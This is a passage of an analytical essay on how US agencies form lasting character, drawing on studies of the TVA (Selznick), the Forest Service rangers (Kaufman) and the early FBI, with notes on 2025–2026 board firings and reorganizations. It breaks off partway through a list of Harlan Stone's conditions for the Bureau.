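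The eight relief bodies lasted about as long as the eight that began by order, and the two groups probably overlap. Roosevelt set up the Works Progress Administration by executive order in 1935 to give jobs to the unemployed. It closed during the Second World War, when unemployment was much lower, and a statute would probably not have saved it. Politicians may also pass founding laws mainly for work they expect to last. If so, bodies with founding laws would outlive the others even if the laws gave them no protection.

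The averages also depend heavily on the 16 survivors, each of which had lasted more than 70 years by 2007. In a group of 25, replacing one typical short-lived body with a survivor raises the average by more than two years.

Boin and colleagues therefore ran regressions on the hazard rate that included several features together and controlled for wars, unemployment and party control. Neither a founding law nor creation by order had a statistically significant effect. The estimate for a founding law pointed toward a somewhat higher risk of termination, but it is very imprecise because there were so few bodies. In the fuller version of the model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to about four times the risk. So the result doesn't confirm Lewis's finding that a statute halves the risk, but it is only weak evidence against it.

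Sunset clauses had no significant effect on survival, and some bodies outlived theirs. Bodies run by a board or commission were more likely than others to end in their first six and a half years or so, and less likely after that. The same was true of bodies independent of any larger agency, except that the change came at about five and a half years.

The results on whether distance from the president helps agencies survive are contradictory. When Boin and colleagues measured distance on a five-point scale, it reduced an agency's chances of survival until the agency was about four years old and improved them afterwards. When they recoded the scale into simpler categories, distance protected young agencies and endangered those older than about 14.

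I would not put much weight on the size of these effects.

Taken literally, the coefficients imply that a board-run body has nearly nine times the risk of other bodies at age two and about an eighth of their risk at age twenty. But it is possible that no single agency went through such a reversal. The New Deal boards included the Textile Labor Relations Board, which closed after three years, as well as much sturdier regulators. Once the fragile boards had closed, only the sturdier ones remained, and that alone could have lowered the average risk among boards.

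Boin and colleagues concluded that designers should aim for adaptability, since no set of founding features guarantees survival. A later study, *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016), gives that advice only limited support. It followed 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011, 74 of which ended, and recorded changes in their published mission statements. Agencies that changed their missions before Congress intervened were more likely to end, while those that avoided change had no clear advantage. But agencies already in trouble may have rewritten their missions to save themselves, which could produce the same pattern.

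Forty-two agencies never changed their mission statements, while 13 changed them at least 20 times. An agency can therefore survive while its official purpose changes often, although a new statement doesn't necessarily change what staff do each day.

### Conduct that outlasts an institution

An agency can survive for a century while its staff completely change their idea of the job. Habits may also outlast the government that formed them. Some of the best statistical evidence that habits can last this way comes from Eastern Europe, where the Habsburg Empire ruled large territories until it collapsed in 1918. Its old border runs through several present-day countries, including Poland, where it separated Habsburg Galicia from lands under Russian rule.

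In *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!*, Becker, Boeckh and colleagues (2011) hypothesized that the Habsburg Empire's localized and well-respected administration had increased citizens' trust in local public services. Communities on both sides of the old border have shared the same formal institutions for about a century, so today's laws can't easily explain a difference between them. The study compares people living within a limited distance of the border, where other conditions should be fairly similar. The 2016 version also uses a geographic regression discontinuity design, which models how outcomes vary with location and tests for a sudden jump at the border.

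"The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!" compares people on either side of the former Habsburg border. Those on the Habsburg side trust the courts and police more, and there is less corruption in both. To check whether the empire was responsible, the paper tests false borders, where no jump should appear, and examines geographic and pre-existing differences between the two sides. It also examines trust between people in general, because the result would reveal little about public administration if people on the Habsburg side were simply more trusting of everyone. These checks supported the conclusion that the empire caused the difference.

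This is good evidence that a state's effect on public administration can outlast the state. It is much weaker evidence about founding statutes or first leaders, because the comparison measures the combined effect of generations of imperial rule. It also does not show how the difference survived. Older officials may have passed it on to younger ones, as Schein's account of culture would suggest. But parents may also have taught their children to expect honest police and to refuse to pay bribes. In that case, a new police force in a formerly Habsburg town could behave better than one across the old border, regardless of who founded it.

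## How leaders and local alliances gave the Tennessee Valley Authority its character

The early years of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that sells electricity in seven southern states, are unusually well documented. Philip Selznick studied the agency during the Second World War and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949. He attributed the agency's character more to the people whose help it needed when it was new than to the wording of its statute or the vision of a founder.

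### A broad law and three directors

During the First World War the federal government built munitions plants and began a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and Congress spent the 1920s arguing over what to do with them. The *Tennessee Valley Authority Act* (1933), reproduced by Milestone Documents, settled the matter by creating a corporation to serve national defense, agriculture and industrial development, improve navigation and control floods. Later sections covered fertilizer, the sale of electricity and planning for the region. The act did not specify which aim should take priority when they conflicted.

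Under section 2 of the *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* (HistoryCentral, 1933), the president appointed three directors with the Senate's consent and named the chairman, and the board chose everyone else. The first directors therefore had more control over hiring than most agency heads get.

President Franklin Roosevelt made Arthur Morgan chairman. Morgan was a flood-control engineer and college president who hoped to improve the valley's whole way of life through planned towns, local crafts and a code of conduct for employees. The other two directors were Harcourt Morgan (no relation) and David Lilienthal. Harcourt Morgan was president of the University of Tennessee and knew the region's farm institutions from working in them. Lilienthal was a young lawyer who had regulated utilities in Wisconsin.

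Within months the three directors split the work. Arthur Morgan took the dams and most of the planning, Harcourt Morgan took farming and fertilizer, and Lilienthal took electric power. Each could then build a program and hire staff for it without much interference from the other two.

The directors kept fighting after the split. Arthur Morgan, the chairman, wanted to cooperate with the private power companies, while Lilienthal wanted cheap public power to replace them. Harcourt Morgan usually sided with Lilienthal, so Arthur Morgan kept losing votes and eventually accused both colleagues publicly of dishonesty. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* judges that the disputes endangered the whole project. Roosevelt called the directors to the White House in March 1938, asked Arthur Morgan for evidence, and removed him when he refused to give any. A federal appeals court later upheld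 the removal, although the act explicitly authorized removal only by Congress, or by the president for breaches of its hiring rules.

It is hard to credit the TVA's character to a single founder. Arthur Morgan held the top post for nearly five years and supervised the first dams, but the policies that lasted longest came mostly from the other two directors.

### Handing over the farm program

Selznick starts with the agency's weak position. The TVA was a newcomer from Washington, private power companies were fighting it in court, and it could not make farmers use its fertilizer. The valley's states already had land-grant colleges (public universities that teach agriculture), with agents in nearly every county. These colleges had worked on the region's farm problems for many years, according to Ball's survey of their cooperation with the TVA, *Study of the work of the land-grant colleges in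 the Tennessee Valley*. The colleges also had a powerful ally in the American Farm Bureau Federation, a national farm lobby with close ties to the county agents.

Harcourt Morgan handed the farm program to the colleges. The TVA supplied fertilizer and much of the money, and county agents found farmers to try the fertilizer on "test-demonstration" farms. The TVA kept a farm department, but many of its staff came from the colleges and kept the colleges' outlook. The directors called this approach "grass roots" democracy, meaning that a federal agency would work through the valley's own institutions. The phrase also gave the TVA an argument in Washington for staying independent of the big federal departments.

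The colleges and their allies then gained influence over matters well beyond fertilizer, including land. The TVA had at first bought wide strips around its reservoirs, partly for conservation and public use. Its farm staff disliked taking farmland out of private hands, and the TVA cut its purchases to little more than the reservoirs required.

The TVA's local alliances also influenced its relations with other federal agencies and the choice of farmers for its demonstrations. The TVA's farm staff worked to keep the Soil Conservation Service out of the valley and opposed the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor farmers and tenants. Both agencies competed with the county agents. The agents tended to pick established landowners for the demonstrations, and the program largely bypassed the Black land-grant colleges.

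Besharov and Khurana (2012), in *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, say the bargain allowed the TVA to survive long enough to develop its power program. In return, the agency defended a fairly prosperous group of farmers and opposed conservation policies it was originally supposed to promote.

The change in land policy is probably the best evidence for this account, because the TVA gave up something it was already doing, and the people who pressed for the change had joined it through the alliance. The choice of farmers is weaker evidence. County agents in other states also worked mainly with better-off landowners, so the colleges may have brought their usual clients with them. Even if they did, the TVA took on those clients because it chose to work through the colleges.

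### Formal and informal co-optation

Selznick called this process co-optation, or bringing outside groups into an organization's decisions to win support or avert opposition. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes the original definition, which refers to threats to the organization's "stability or existence". Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation.

In formal co-optation, an agency publicly gives outsiders a role because it needs to look legitimate or needs a convenient way to reach people. The outsiders share the work and some of the blame, but not much power. The valley's soil associations are an example. Farmers belonged to them and helped run them, and by mid-1949 the associations covered 115 of the valley's 125 counties. But they mainly bought and handled fertilizer, and they had little say in what the TVA did elsewhere.

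In informal co-optation, an agency gives a real share of power to a group that could otherwise hurt it. It usually does so quietly, because admitting the arrangement would undermine its claim to serve everyone. The TVA's contracts with the colleges were public, but it did not advertise how much the colleges' views influenced its decisions about land and rival federal programs.

One way to tell the two apart is to see whether the agency goes ahead when the partner objects. If it does, the partner probably had only a formal role. Co-optation also differs from capture, in which regulation steadily shifts to favor the regulated industry. Co-optation requires neither a regulator nor an industry, and the agency itself often starts it.

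*Desperately Seeking Selznick* offers some statistical support for the general idea. It analyzes five years of performance data from 500 organizations and concludes that outside partners in a public organization's network can bias its actions toward its better-off clients. Selznick described the same pattern, but the study examines network management in established organizations, so it doesn't show that early partners have more influence than later ones.

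### How an organization comes to be valued for itself

Eight years later, Selznick turned the lesson into a general theory in a second book. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) argues that both books are concerned with how means affect ends, though scholars often treat the second as a separate line of work. For example, when an agency accepts help in order to survive, that help may change the agency's purpose.

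Selznick's *Leadership in Administration* (1957) starts by distinguishing an organization, which is a tool for doing a job, from an institution, which people value for its own sake. An organization becomes an institution as its members and clients come to depend on it for things such as status, friendship and a sense of purpose. AcaWiki's *Leadership in administration* gives the book's test as expendability, meaning whether people would drop the existing arrangement if a more efficient one came along. People will generally replace a filing system without regret, but staff may fight for a department even when others could now do all its work.

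An organization may also acquire a distinctive competence, an ability to do one kind of work especially well because its staff, methods and outside relationships all suit that work. This is usually an advantage, but Betz quotes Selznick as saying that such an organization becomes "ill adapted to the fulfillment of other purposes", including closely related ones. The Social Security Administration's trouble with disability benefits fits this pattern well.

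Commitments hold the agency's character in place. Betz's thesis lists the sources of commitment that Selznick identified in the TVA study: the demands of keeping an organization together, its established methods, the social background of its staff, its surroundings, and the new interests that its own activity creates. Any of these commitments makes some later choices harder. For example, once the TVA's farm department consisted largely of college people, a director who wanted to work with poor tenants would have had to fight the department first.

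Selznick therefore distinguished routine decisions, which keep an organization running, from critical ones, which change what it is able or willing to do. Critical decisions can be hard to recognize at the time. Besharov and Khurana point out that the choice to work through local agencies looked like a question of how to administer a farm program.

The choice of early staff is critical for the same reason. Selznick thought that a new organization's leaders should recruit an "institutional core" of people who already shared its values, train them into a unified group, and protect them from pressure to produce quick results. The Forest Service took this recruitment and training much further than the TVA did. Later the organization needs fewer visionaries and more administrators. Once most staff have absorbed the values, leaders can safely let them make more decisions, because they will defend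 the official aims without being told to.

All this gives first leaders an advantage over their successors, but Selznick did not think founders could do whatever they wanted. He argued in *Leadership in Administration* that leaders have to work within the values of their staff, the surrounding community and society at large. Leaders can also fail by never settling on a clear purpose, since doing so makes enemies, and the organization then drifts with whatever pressure is strongest. Selznick supported his theory with illustrations, but he did not compare organizations that chose their early staff carefully with similar ones that didn't.

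### Pessimism, power and myth

In a 1955 essay, "Metaphysical Pathos and the Theory of Bureaucracy", the sociologist Alvin Gouldner accused Selznick of needless pessimism. Selznick had written at length about how organizations frustrate the ideals of the people who build them. Gouldner replied that organizations can keep defeating democracy only if people keep rebuilding it, and that a theory should explain both the defeats and the rebuilding.

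The TVA's own history supports this criticism of the 1949 book. Its directors conceded a great deal on farming but much less on electricity, where Lilienthal fought the private companies for years and the TVA took over a large part of their territory. So organizations don't have to concede everything to their surroundings, and leaders have some choice about where to concede. Selznick largely accepts this in his 1957 book. Besharov and Khurana add that Selznick, especially in his later work, thought ideals could not survive without some form of bureaucracy.

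A second objection is to Selznick's causal account, which often explained the farm alliance by what the TVA needed to survive. Colignon (1996), in *Power Plays*, reexamined the same history with a conflict model, in which the TVA's form came out of New Deal power struggles and "ruthless domination" by the winners. On this view, an organization has no needs of its own, so the explanation lies in what particular people wanted and which of them won.

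The objection has force in Harcourt Morgan's case. He had run a land-grant university and would probably have favored the colleges even if nobody had threatened the TVA. If so, Roosevelt largely settled the matter when he chose Morgan as a director. The timing also raises doubts that the TVA made its bargain with the colleges only to survive, because it did so in its first two years, when the main danger came from power companies and not from farmers. In Selznick's defense, the Farm Bureau did become a useful friend in Congress, which may explain why the arrangement lasted even if it doesn't explain why it began. Both accounts agree about who gained and who lost.

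The political scientist Erwin Hargrove followed the TVA's leaders up to 1990 in *Prisoners of Myth* (1994) and put more emphasis on belief. Lilienthal and others had told a stirring story about an agency that developed a whole region in partnership with its people. Hargrove argued that later leaders still believed this story after the TVA had become mainly a power company, and that this made them slow to see that their critics might be right.

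American Heritage's history of the TVA describes something similar. By the mid-1970s farmers, ratepayers and owners of strip-mined land were all attacking the agency, and its headquarters staff, apparently mystified, responded with piles of defensive press releases. Hargrove's argument mostly builds on Selznick's. Selznick had treated the grass-roots doctrine mainly as a way to win allies, and Hargrove showed what could happen when an agency's own leaders believed it.

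### Coal, nuclear power and a new board

The farm alliance lasted for some time as the conditions of the 1930s passed, but it does not seem to have fixed the TVA's character for good. The National Archives' *Tennessee Valley Authority, Agricultural Relations Correspondence* lists files from 1935 to 1976, so the unit, or at least its correspondence, continued for about four decades. By the end of that period, however, farmers were among the TVA's angriest critics, and the farm program was a small part of its work.

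Power generation came to dominate the TVA's work. The agency ran short of good dam sites and in the 1950s built large coal plants, partly to supply the government's nuclear weapons program. Despite its conservation mandate, it became one of the country's biggest buyers of strip-mined coal. In 1959 Congress let it finance its power system by selling bonds. It then planned 17 nuclear reactors and eventually finished seven.

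Lilienthal's program outlasted both Morgans', but it is less clear that his influence as a founder was the reason. Selling electricity brought in money every year and regional planning did not, so almost any board would have had reason to favor electricity. The TVA's habit of building on a grand scale may be a better example of a founder's influence, since the agency kept building reactors even as growth in demand slowed in the 1970s. But many private utilities with different founders made the same mistake.

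A 2004 act also replaced the three directors with a board of nine, as recorded in U.S. Code's *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* (2008), and the board now picks its own chair under TVA's *Bylaws of the Tennessee Valley Authority*. Neither change protected members from being fired. President Donald Trump fired three in 2025, all Democrats according to an opening statement at the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025), which criticized the firings for breaking a convention of bipartisan boards. Three seats were already empty, according to Alabama Daily News' *Senate confirms Randall Jones, 3 others to TVA board*, so the firings left the board without the five members it needs for a quorum.

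Four Trump appointees joined the board in January 2026. Within weeks the board voted to keep the Kingston and Cumberland coal plants open for the "foreseeable future", according to Power 107's *TVA to keep two coal-fired power plants operating indefinitely*. An earlier board had decided to close both by 2028. The vote was unanimous, and the board still had three members from before the firings, so the new appointees were not alone in their support. Even so, it is hard to see the founding's influence in a reversal that came so soon after the board's membership changed.

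In a letter, Rep. Cohen's office (2026) objected that the TVA had prepared the reversal without public notice or a chance to comment. Barnes (2026), writing for the advocacy group Appalachian Voices in *Years in the making, TVA's long-term energy plan misses the mark*, argues that politics and industry influenced the plan the board adopted in August more than household customers did. The plan calls for more gas plants to serve data centers. These complaints resemble the pattern Selznick described, in which well-organized interests count for more than the unorganized public. But the demand from data centers does not date from the 1930s, and the similarity may show only that any large power supplier faces the same pressures.

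There is more continuity among the staff. In November 2026 the board made Mike Skaggs its permanent chief executive. According to West Kentucky Star's *TVA solidifies leadership team*, he had spent more than 25 years at the TVA, some of them at its Browns Ferry nuclear plant. The four new directors had also backed advanced nuclear power at their Senate hearing (S&P Global, 2025), so the appointees and the engineers want much the same thing on this subject, and it is hard to tell whose preference is deciding policy.

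A dispute between them would be more informative, but the board may soon have too few directors for one to occur. *Chattanooga lawyer nominated to TVA board* (Chattanooga Times Free Press, 2026) reports that Trump named four nominees on December 3 and that the board will likely lose its quorum again in January. When the board lost its quorum in 2025, the staff kept the power on, but the long-term energy plan had to wait for a new board.

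## How the US Forest Service recruited and trained rangers to share one outlook

Like the TVA's farm program, the US Forest Service relied on universities for its professionals. But its founder had helped set up the most important of the schools, and the agency kept shaping its recruits throughout their careers. By the 1950s it had about 800 district rangers. Most worked far from any superior, yet they handled similar problems in much the same way.

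### Pinchot wins the forests

From 1891 presidents could set aside public land as forest reserves, which the Interior Department managed. The first rangers had only a vague idea of their duties. The Forest History Society (2017) reports that Edward Allen arrived for work in Washington State in 1898 and waited for instructions. His supervisor pointed out that Allen's letter of appointment made him a forest ranger, "so go out and range!" While the Interior Department still managed the reserves, the *Forest Reserve Manual* put each supervisor in full charge of a reserve's staff and business, and required supervisors to keep a saddle horse at their own expense.

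The government's trained foresters worked in a small Agriculture Department bureau that gave advice about forests but controlled none. Its head, Gifford Pinchot, had studied forestry in France and wanted control of the forest reserves. In 1903 Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, denounced the proposed transfer and called the bureau a "cheat and a fraud". Pinchot publicized the bureau's work until much of the press believed that nobody else had its expertise. He also built a coalition that included women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organizations and the National Board of Trade. Several members of the House Public Lands Committee who had voted with Cannon changed sides, and Congress approved the transfer in 1905. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) treats Pinchot's success as a leading case of an agency earning its own freedom of action.

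Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that, according to Carpenter, Congress had not anticipated when it passed the 1905 act. Western politicians were furious, and in 1907 Congress barred presidents from creating new reserves in six western states. But the grazing fees survived, and the Supreme Court upheld the agency's grazing rules in 1911. The fees are good evidence of a founder's personal influence, because Pinchot imposed them against the wishes of some groups that had backed the transfer, and they remained after he left office.

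### The founding letter and the Use Book

The transfer act gave little guidance on how to manage a forest. The agency's founding mandate came more from a letter that Pinchot drafted and the Secretary of Agriculture signed on the day of the transfer. It committed the agency to using the forests' wood, water and grass for the permanent benefit of the whole people, and to settling local questions on local grounds. Where interests conflicted, officials were to seek "the greatest good of the greatest number in the long run". A ranger could not use this standard to work out how many sheep a hillside would support.

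The "Use Book", a pocket-sized manual that Pinchot's staff issued the same year, was much more practical. It explained how to issue grazing permits, sell timber and deal with trespassers, and it told rangers that no duty was more important than protecting the reserves from fire.

Pinchot wanted recruits with practical experience more than book learning. A later Department of Agriculture circular, *Government forest work*, describes the job. Rangers had to pass a civil-service examination, fight fires, build trails and telephone lines, and feed themselves and a horse where food was scarce. In Alaska they also had to navigate a seagoing launch. They might earn as little as $900 a year, according to Forest History Today (2003).

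Most of the first rangers were local outdoorsmen, not professional foresters. Rangers with forestry degrees, the kind later scholars studied, became typical only after Pinchot left.

### The forestry schools

When Pinchot joined the government in 1898, the first forestry schools in the United States were just opening, at Cornell and on the Biltmore estate in North Carolina. In 1900 Pinchot's family gave Yale the money to start another. Pinchot's friend and colleague Henry Graves was its first head, and its students spent summers on the Pinchot estate in Pennsylvania. Pinchot also helped found the Society of American Foresters that year.

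President William Howard Taft fired Pinchot in January 1910 after a public quarrel over Interior's handling of coal lands. Graves left Yale to become the next chief, and the three chiefs after him all had Yale forestry degrees. People from this small circle led the Forest Service until 1939, though Pinchot himself had run it for only five years.

More universities opened forestry schools, and the agency hired heavily from them. Before applying for a permanent job, students had often learned the same methods and values, and many had worked a summer or two in the national forests. The agency's public image probably also helped it attract people who would fit in. Forest History Today describes a genre of novels about heroic rangers, some with admiring forewords by Pinchot or later leaders.

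The agency also expected rangers' wives to help with its work. According to the Forest History Society (2018), wives put up visiting officials and sometimes bought tools with their own money, and one handled most of her husband's correspondence for thirty years. If a wife declined such work, supervisors considered her disloyal, and her husband tended not to stay long. So the rangers who remained had been selected partly by their wives' willingness to help, as well as by the examination.

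### What Kaufman found in five ranger districts

Herbert Kaufman, whose count of surviving agencies appears earlier, also wrote the classic study of this system, *The Forest Ranger* (1960). In *Music of the Squares*, Kaufman (1989) recalls wanting to know how decisions get made in an organization. He had no special interest in forestry, but a research institute happened to be starting a study of it. Rangers suited his question because they did similar jobs in different places and had real discretion. The first version covered a single district. Resources for the Future, a research organization, later paid for Kaufman to extend it to five districts in different parts of the country.

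Kaufman began with reasons to expect the agency to fall apart. Districts were large and remote, the work ranged from timber sales to campgrounds, and no two forests had quite the same problems. Rangers had their own opinions, and they lived among the ranchers and loggers whose requests they had to judge. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector* highlights the danger that they would "go native" and put their neighbors' wishes ahead of the agency's.

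The agency countered these pressures partly by making decisions in advance, which Kaufman called "preformed" decisions. Officials anticipated the situations rangers would meet, sorted them into categories and set out what to do in each. If a rancher asked to put more cattle on a meadow, the ranger would identify the type of request and follow the steps for it, which might include sending it to a superior. He wouldn't have to weigh the nation's long-run good against the rancher's needs.

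Superiors had other ways to find out whether rangers were following the rules. Rangers kept official diaries of how they spent their time and filed frequent reports. A ranger who wanted to hide something would have had to make all these records agree, and even then a member of the public could expose it by appealing to a higher office. Inspectors also visited, a practice that was well established long before Kaufman arrived. In *Outline Used for Forest Inspections*, written when the agency still called its regions "districts" (before 1930), Cecil wanted a supervisor or deputy to inspect every ranger district at least once a year.

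Frequent transfers weakened rangers' ties to any one community. They also gave rangers varied experience, and since the agency filled its senior posts from within, ambitious rangers had good reason to agree to move. *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves* (O'Leary, 2009) describes the career of Claude Ferguson, a forester who started as a fire lookout in Missouri in 1940. By 1966 he had worked in Wisconsin, Illinois and several parts of Michigan, and had held two posts in a regional office in Milwaukee before moving to Indiana.

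### Why orders were not enough

Kaufman thought these controls explained only part of the rangers' uniformity. An inspector might come once a year, while a ranger made decisions every day, many in situations the manuals didn't cover. A ranger who disliked a policy could carry it out slowly or badly without clearly breaking a rule, and one who supported it but lacked the skill would also fail. So the agency tried to choose people with both the will and the ability to do what its leaders wanted, and then to develop both qualities in them.

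Forestry school gave recruits the skills and some of the values. The agency added its own training, and older officers served as examples (two of the mechanisms on Schein's list). Leaders also asked field staff for their views before issuing a policy, which let them deal with objections early. Promotion from within meant that a ranger's superiors had usually been rangers themselves. Eventually most rangers wanted to do what the agency would have ordered. In a phrase O'Leary quotes, they tended to "value the organization more than they value[d] getting their own way".

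Kaufman was also studying the government of New York City, where officials fought constantly over goals and methods. In *Music of the Squares*, he attributes the contrast with the Forest Service to the agency's skill at instilling common values. He argues that size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Forest Service had enough different duties to produce bitter factions too.

This is plausible, but Kaufman's study can't show how much each device contributed, because all five districts used all of them. He also studied people who had stayed. If those who disagreed had left or never applied, selection could explain much of the unity that training seems to have produced. Comparing the Forest Service with an agency that managed similar land but recruited less carefully would have helped more than studying additional ranger districts.

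Kaufman found the agency's success disturbing. It reminded him of *Brave New World* and *1984*, although he did not think anyone had brainwashed the rangers. He also worried that people who thought so much alike would be slow to notice when conditions changed, which he called "the hazards of managerial success". Expecting complaints, he had the agency check his descriptive chapters before he showed it his conclusions. The agency raised no objections, and he learned much later that its officers had been delighted with the book.

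### Putting out every fire

Fire policy may be an example of the hazard. In August 1910, seven months after Taft fired Pinchot, high winds drove fires across about three million acres of Idaho and Montana. More than 80 people died, most of them firefighters. Many foresters concluded that with more men, roads and lookouts they could have stopped the fires while they were small. William Greeley, who ran the region, and his deputy, Ferdinand Silcox, both later became chief of the Forest Service.

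Some western landowners already criticized this policy and favored "light burning", setting small fires to clear brush, as Native Americans had long done. Foresters generally dismissed the practice as unscientific, and it threatened young trees they hoped to harvest one day.

In 1935, after several bad fire seasons, Silcox introduced the "10 a.m. policy". Crews were to control every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. If they failed, they were to aim for 10 a.m. the next day, and so on. The policy was an especially clear example of a preformed decision, because rangers did not have to judge whether a particular fire was doing any harm.

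Longleaf pine in the South depends on frequent fire, and so do many of the West's ponderosa pine forests, where light fires used to clear the ground every few years. When crews put these fires out, brush and small trees built up and later fires burned hotter. By the 1930s, researchers in the South, including some of the agency's own, had evidence that burning could help. In *Fire and Water* (1962), the political scientist Ashley Schiff argued that the agency's crusade against fire had distorted its research and delayed its response to the evidence. The agency was able to learn, and in 1943 it began to allow controlled burning in some southern pine forests, but for another 35 years it kept its general rule of putting fires out.

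In the early 1970s the Forest Service began letting some lightning fires burn in wilderness areas, and in 1978 it dropped the 10 a.m. policy. A shared outlook was probably not the only reason the change took so long. Under a 1908 law, the agency could spend whatever it needed on fire emergencies and ask Congress for the money afterwards, so it had little financial reason to let a fire burn. Congress ended that arrangement at about the time the agency dropped the policy.

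Kaufman had warned that so much consensus might make it hard for the Forest Service to adapt, including to political change, and he came to think that events had confirmed this worry. In *Let's Look Again*, he replied to Fleischman, a critic who had accused him of ignoring the agency's political setting in his study. Kaufman pointed to his earlier warning and called the concern "justified".

### New laws and new kinds of staff

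Most of the pressure to adapt came from outside. From 1970 federal agencies had to publish environmental impact statements for major projects, and a 1976 law required the Forest Service to plan with teams from several disciplines and to involve the public. The agency hired many more wildlife biologists, hydrologists and archaeologists, who had learned their professional values outside forestry school. Tipple and Wellman (1991), in *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later*, conclude that these laws and greater public involvement had opened up an agency that was relatively closed in the 1950s. Rangers once concerned mainly with efficiency and economy now also had to be representative and responsive.

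The workforce became less uniform in other ways. The first female district ranger started in 1979. In 1981, the agency settled a discrimination suit by agreeing to employ many more women in California.

Ferguson's story shows how the new laws changed what a dissenting forester could do. In the early 1970s, his successor as supervisor of Indiana's Hoosier National Forest decided to allow trails for off-road vehicles. Written public comments ran 20 to 1 against the plan. Ferguson secretly helped the Izaak Walton League, a conservation group, draft an appeal against the plan and its impact statement. When the group sued in October 1974, he gave it an affidavit. A court halted the trails five days later.

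O'Leary presents the case partly as a sign of how far the agency had moved from the one Kaufman described. But Ferguson was a product of that older agency, and he accused his superiors of breaking the agency's own standards for building trails. His training may have instilled those standards so firmly that he resisted a supervisor who wanted to try something different. Ferguson had also been based in the same Indiana town since 1966, long enough to form the kind of local alliances that frequent transfers were meant to prevent.

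The new laws changed timber production, the agency's main business, more slowly. The agency was still cutting about 12 billion board feet a year in the late 1980s, more than a decade after the 1976 law. By the late 1990s the cut had fallen by more than two-thirds, largely because courts enforced protections for the northern spotted owl and other wildlife. Foresters' belief in timber production may have contributed to the delay, but Congress also kept funding large timber sales, and rural counties received a share of the revenue.

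### The reorganization of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration began a reorganization that could disrupt the ranger system more directly. The aims in the Agriculture Secretary's memo included matching the department's workforce to its budget, moving staff out of the Washington area and removing layers of management, according to Western Foresters' *USDA Forest Service Reorganization*. Under the plan that followed in March 2026, 15 state-based directors would replace nine regional offices, Chaney (2026) reports in *Forest Service headquarters to move from D.C. to Salt Lake City*. E&E News' *Forest Service to move headquarters to Utah* reports that about 260 headquarters jobs would go to Utah and 130 would stay in Washington.

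In October, a federal judge blocked the Agriculture Department's plan to relocate thousands of employees and close regional offices (Gardner, *Judge Stops USDA's Radical Restructuring, For Now*, 2026). KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks federal plan to relocate US Forest Service to Utah* describes the ruling as only a two-month stay. The judge found that the administration had probably broken the law by going ahead without Congress's approval. About a week later, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said the administration was still "full-bore ahead" (ABC News, *Agriculture secretary says agency is "full-bore ahead" on Forest Service reorganization*, 2026).

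Kaufman's rangers accepted transfers as a step toward promotion. By contrast, The Daily News' *US Forest Service names new chief after unexpected departure* (2026) reports that some critics of the 2026 plan think it is meant to make people quit, and that the agency has already lost more than 5,800 jobs under the administration. Losses on that scale could leave too few experienced staff to train their successors.

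Tom Schultz, whom President Trump appointed chief of the Forest Service in February 2025, came from a timber company and had never worked for the agency. He unexpectedly stepped down on December 3, 2026, and Secretary Rollins replaced him with Jacque Buchanan, a career employee who had run a national forest and then a region. Montana Free Press' *Jacque Buchanan named new USFS chief after Schultz abruptly resigns* (2026) quotes a former chief, Dale Bosworth, who sees advantages in both kinds of leader but thinks career professionals have been helpful because they don't necessarily side with a party. Buchanan's appointment restores promotion from within, at least for now. It is weak evidence that the old culture is returning, since Rollins is also the reorganization's main defender.

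### Pinchot or the profession?

Pinchot deserves much of the credit for the transfer, the fees and the early rules. His influence on the rangers' shared outlook is harder to judge, because he also helped build the profession that trained them.

Comparisons with other agencies suggest that Gifford Pinchot was not essential to every part of the Forest Service's system for recruiting and training rangers. American Affairs' *Personnel Is Policy* argues that many federal bureaus of the period deliberately built vocations around a single subject. The Public Health Service put its doctors in uniform in 1871, before there were any forest rangers, and the Coast and Geodetic Survey adopted uniforms in 1917. These bureaus also recruited experts and built national networks. This looks more like Stinchcombe's imprinting, in which organizations take on features of the period when they were founded, than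 the work of one leader, although few of the other bureaus had a founder whose family had paid for a professional school.

The history of fire policy suggests that the forestry profession shaped the rangers' outlook more than Pinchot did. Pinchot made fire a priority, but Silcox turned that priority into a rule with a deadline, 25 years after Pinchot had left. The National Park Service, whose creation Pinchot opposed, also spent decades trying to put out every fire, under a program set up by a former Forest Service forester. It changed its policy in 1968, ten years before the Forest Service did, after a committee led by a wildlife biologist advised it to treat fire as a natural part of the landscape.

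## How J. Edgar Hoover's personal control shaped the FBI

J. Edgar Hoover led the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Justice Department's investigative agency, for 48 years, until he died in office in 1972. Gifford Pinchot, by contrast, led the Forest Service for five years, and forestry schools did much to shape its rangers. If any one leader has set the habits of a US agency, it is probably Hoover. But the Bureau was already 16 years old when he took over, and the man who appointed him set the terms of the job.

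### An order instead of a statute

The Justice Department used to borrow detectives from the Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, but Congress banned the practice in 1908. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), from a Senate investigation led by Frank Church, describe how Attorney General Charles Bonaparte responded by ordering the creation of a Bureau of Investigation, which became the FBI in 1935. The Bureau had no founding statute, though Congress regularly funded it. Some House members wanted safeguards, but they got only Bonaparte's assurance that the Attorney General "knows, or ought to know" what the agents were doing.

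In 1916 Congress also let the Attorney General order "other investigations" into matters under the control of the Justice or State Department. Hoover relied on that wording twenty years later.

After the First World War the Bureau began targeting radicals. Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer put Hoover, who was 24, in charge of a new General Intelligence Division in 1919. On January 2, 1920, agents in 33 cities rounded up about 10,000 suspected communists, including many US citizens and many people who belonged to neither communist party. Hoover objected to letting the arrested aliens out on bail to see their lawyers. He also urged immigration officials to keep holding people without proof against them, in case evidence turned up later. Corruption scandals followed under President Warren Harding, and by 1924 the Bureau had a terrible reputation.

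The new Attorney General that year, Harlan Fiske Stone, had joined a public protest against the raids. He forced out the Bureau's director and set these conditions for its future work:

- The Bureau would investigate only violations of law.
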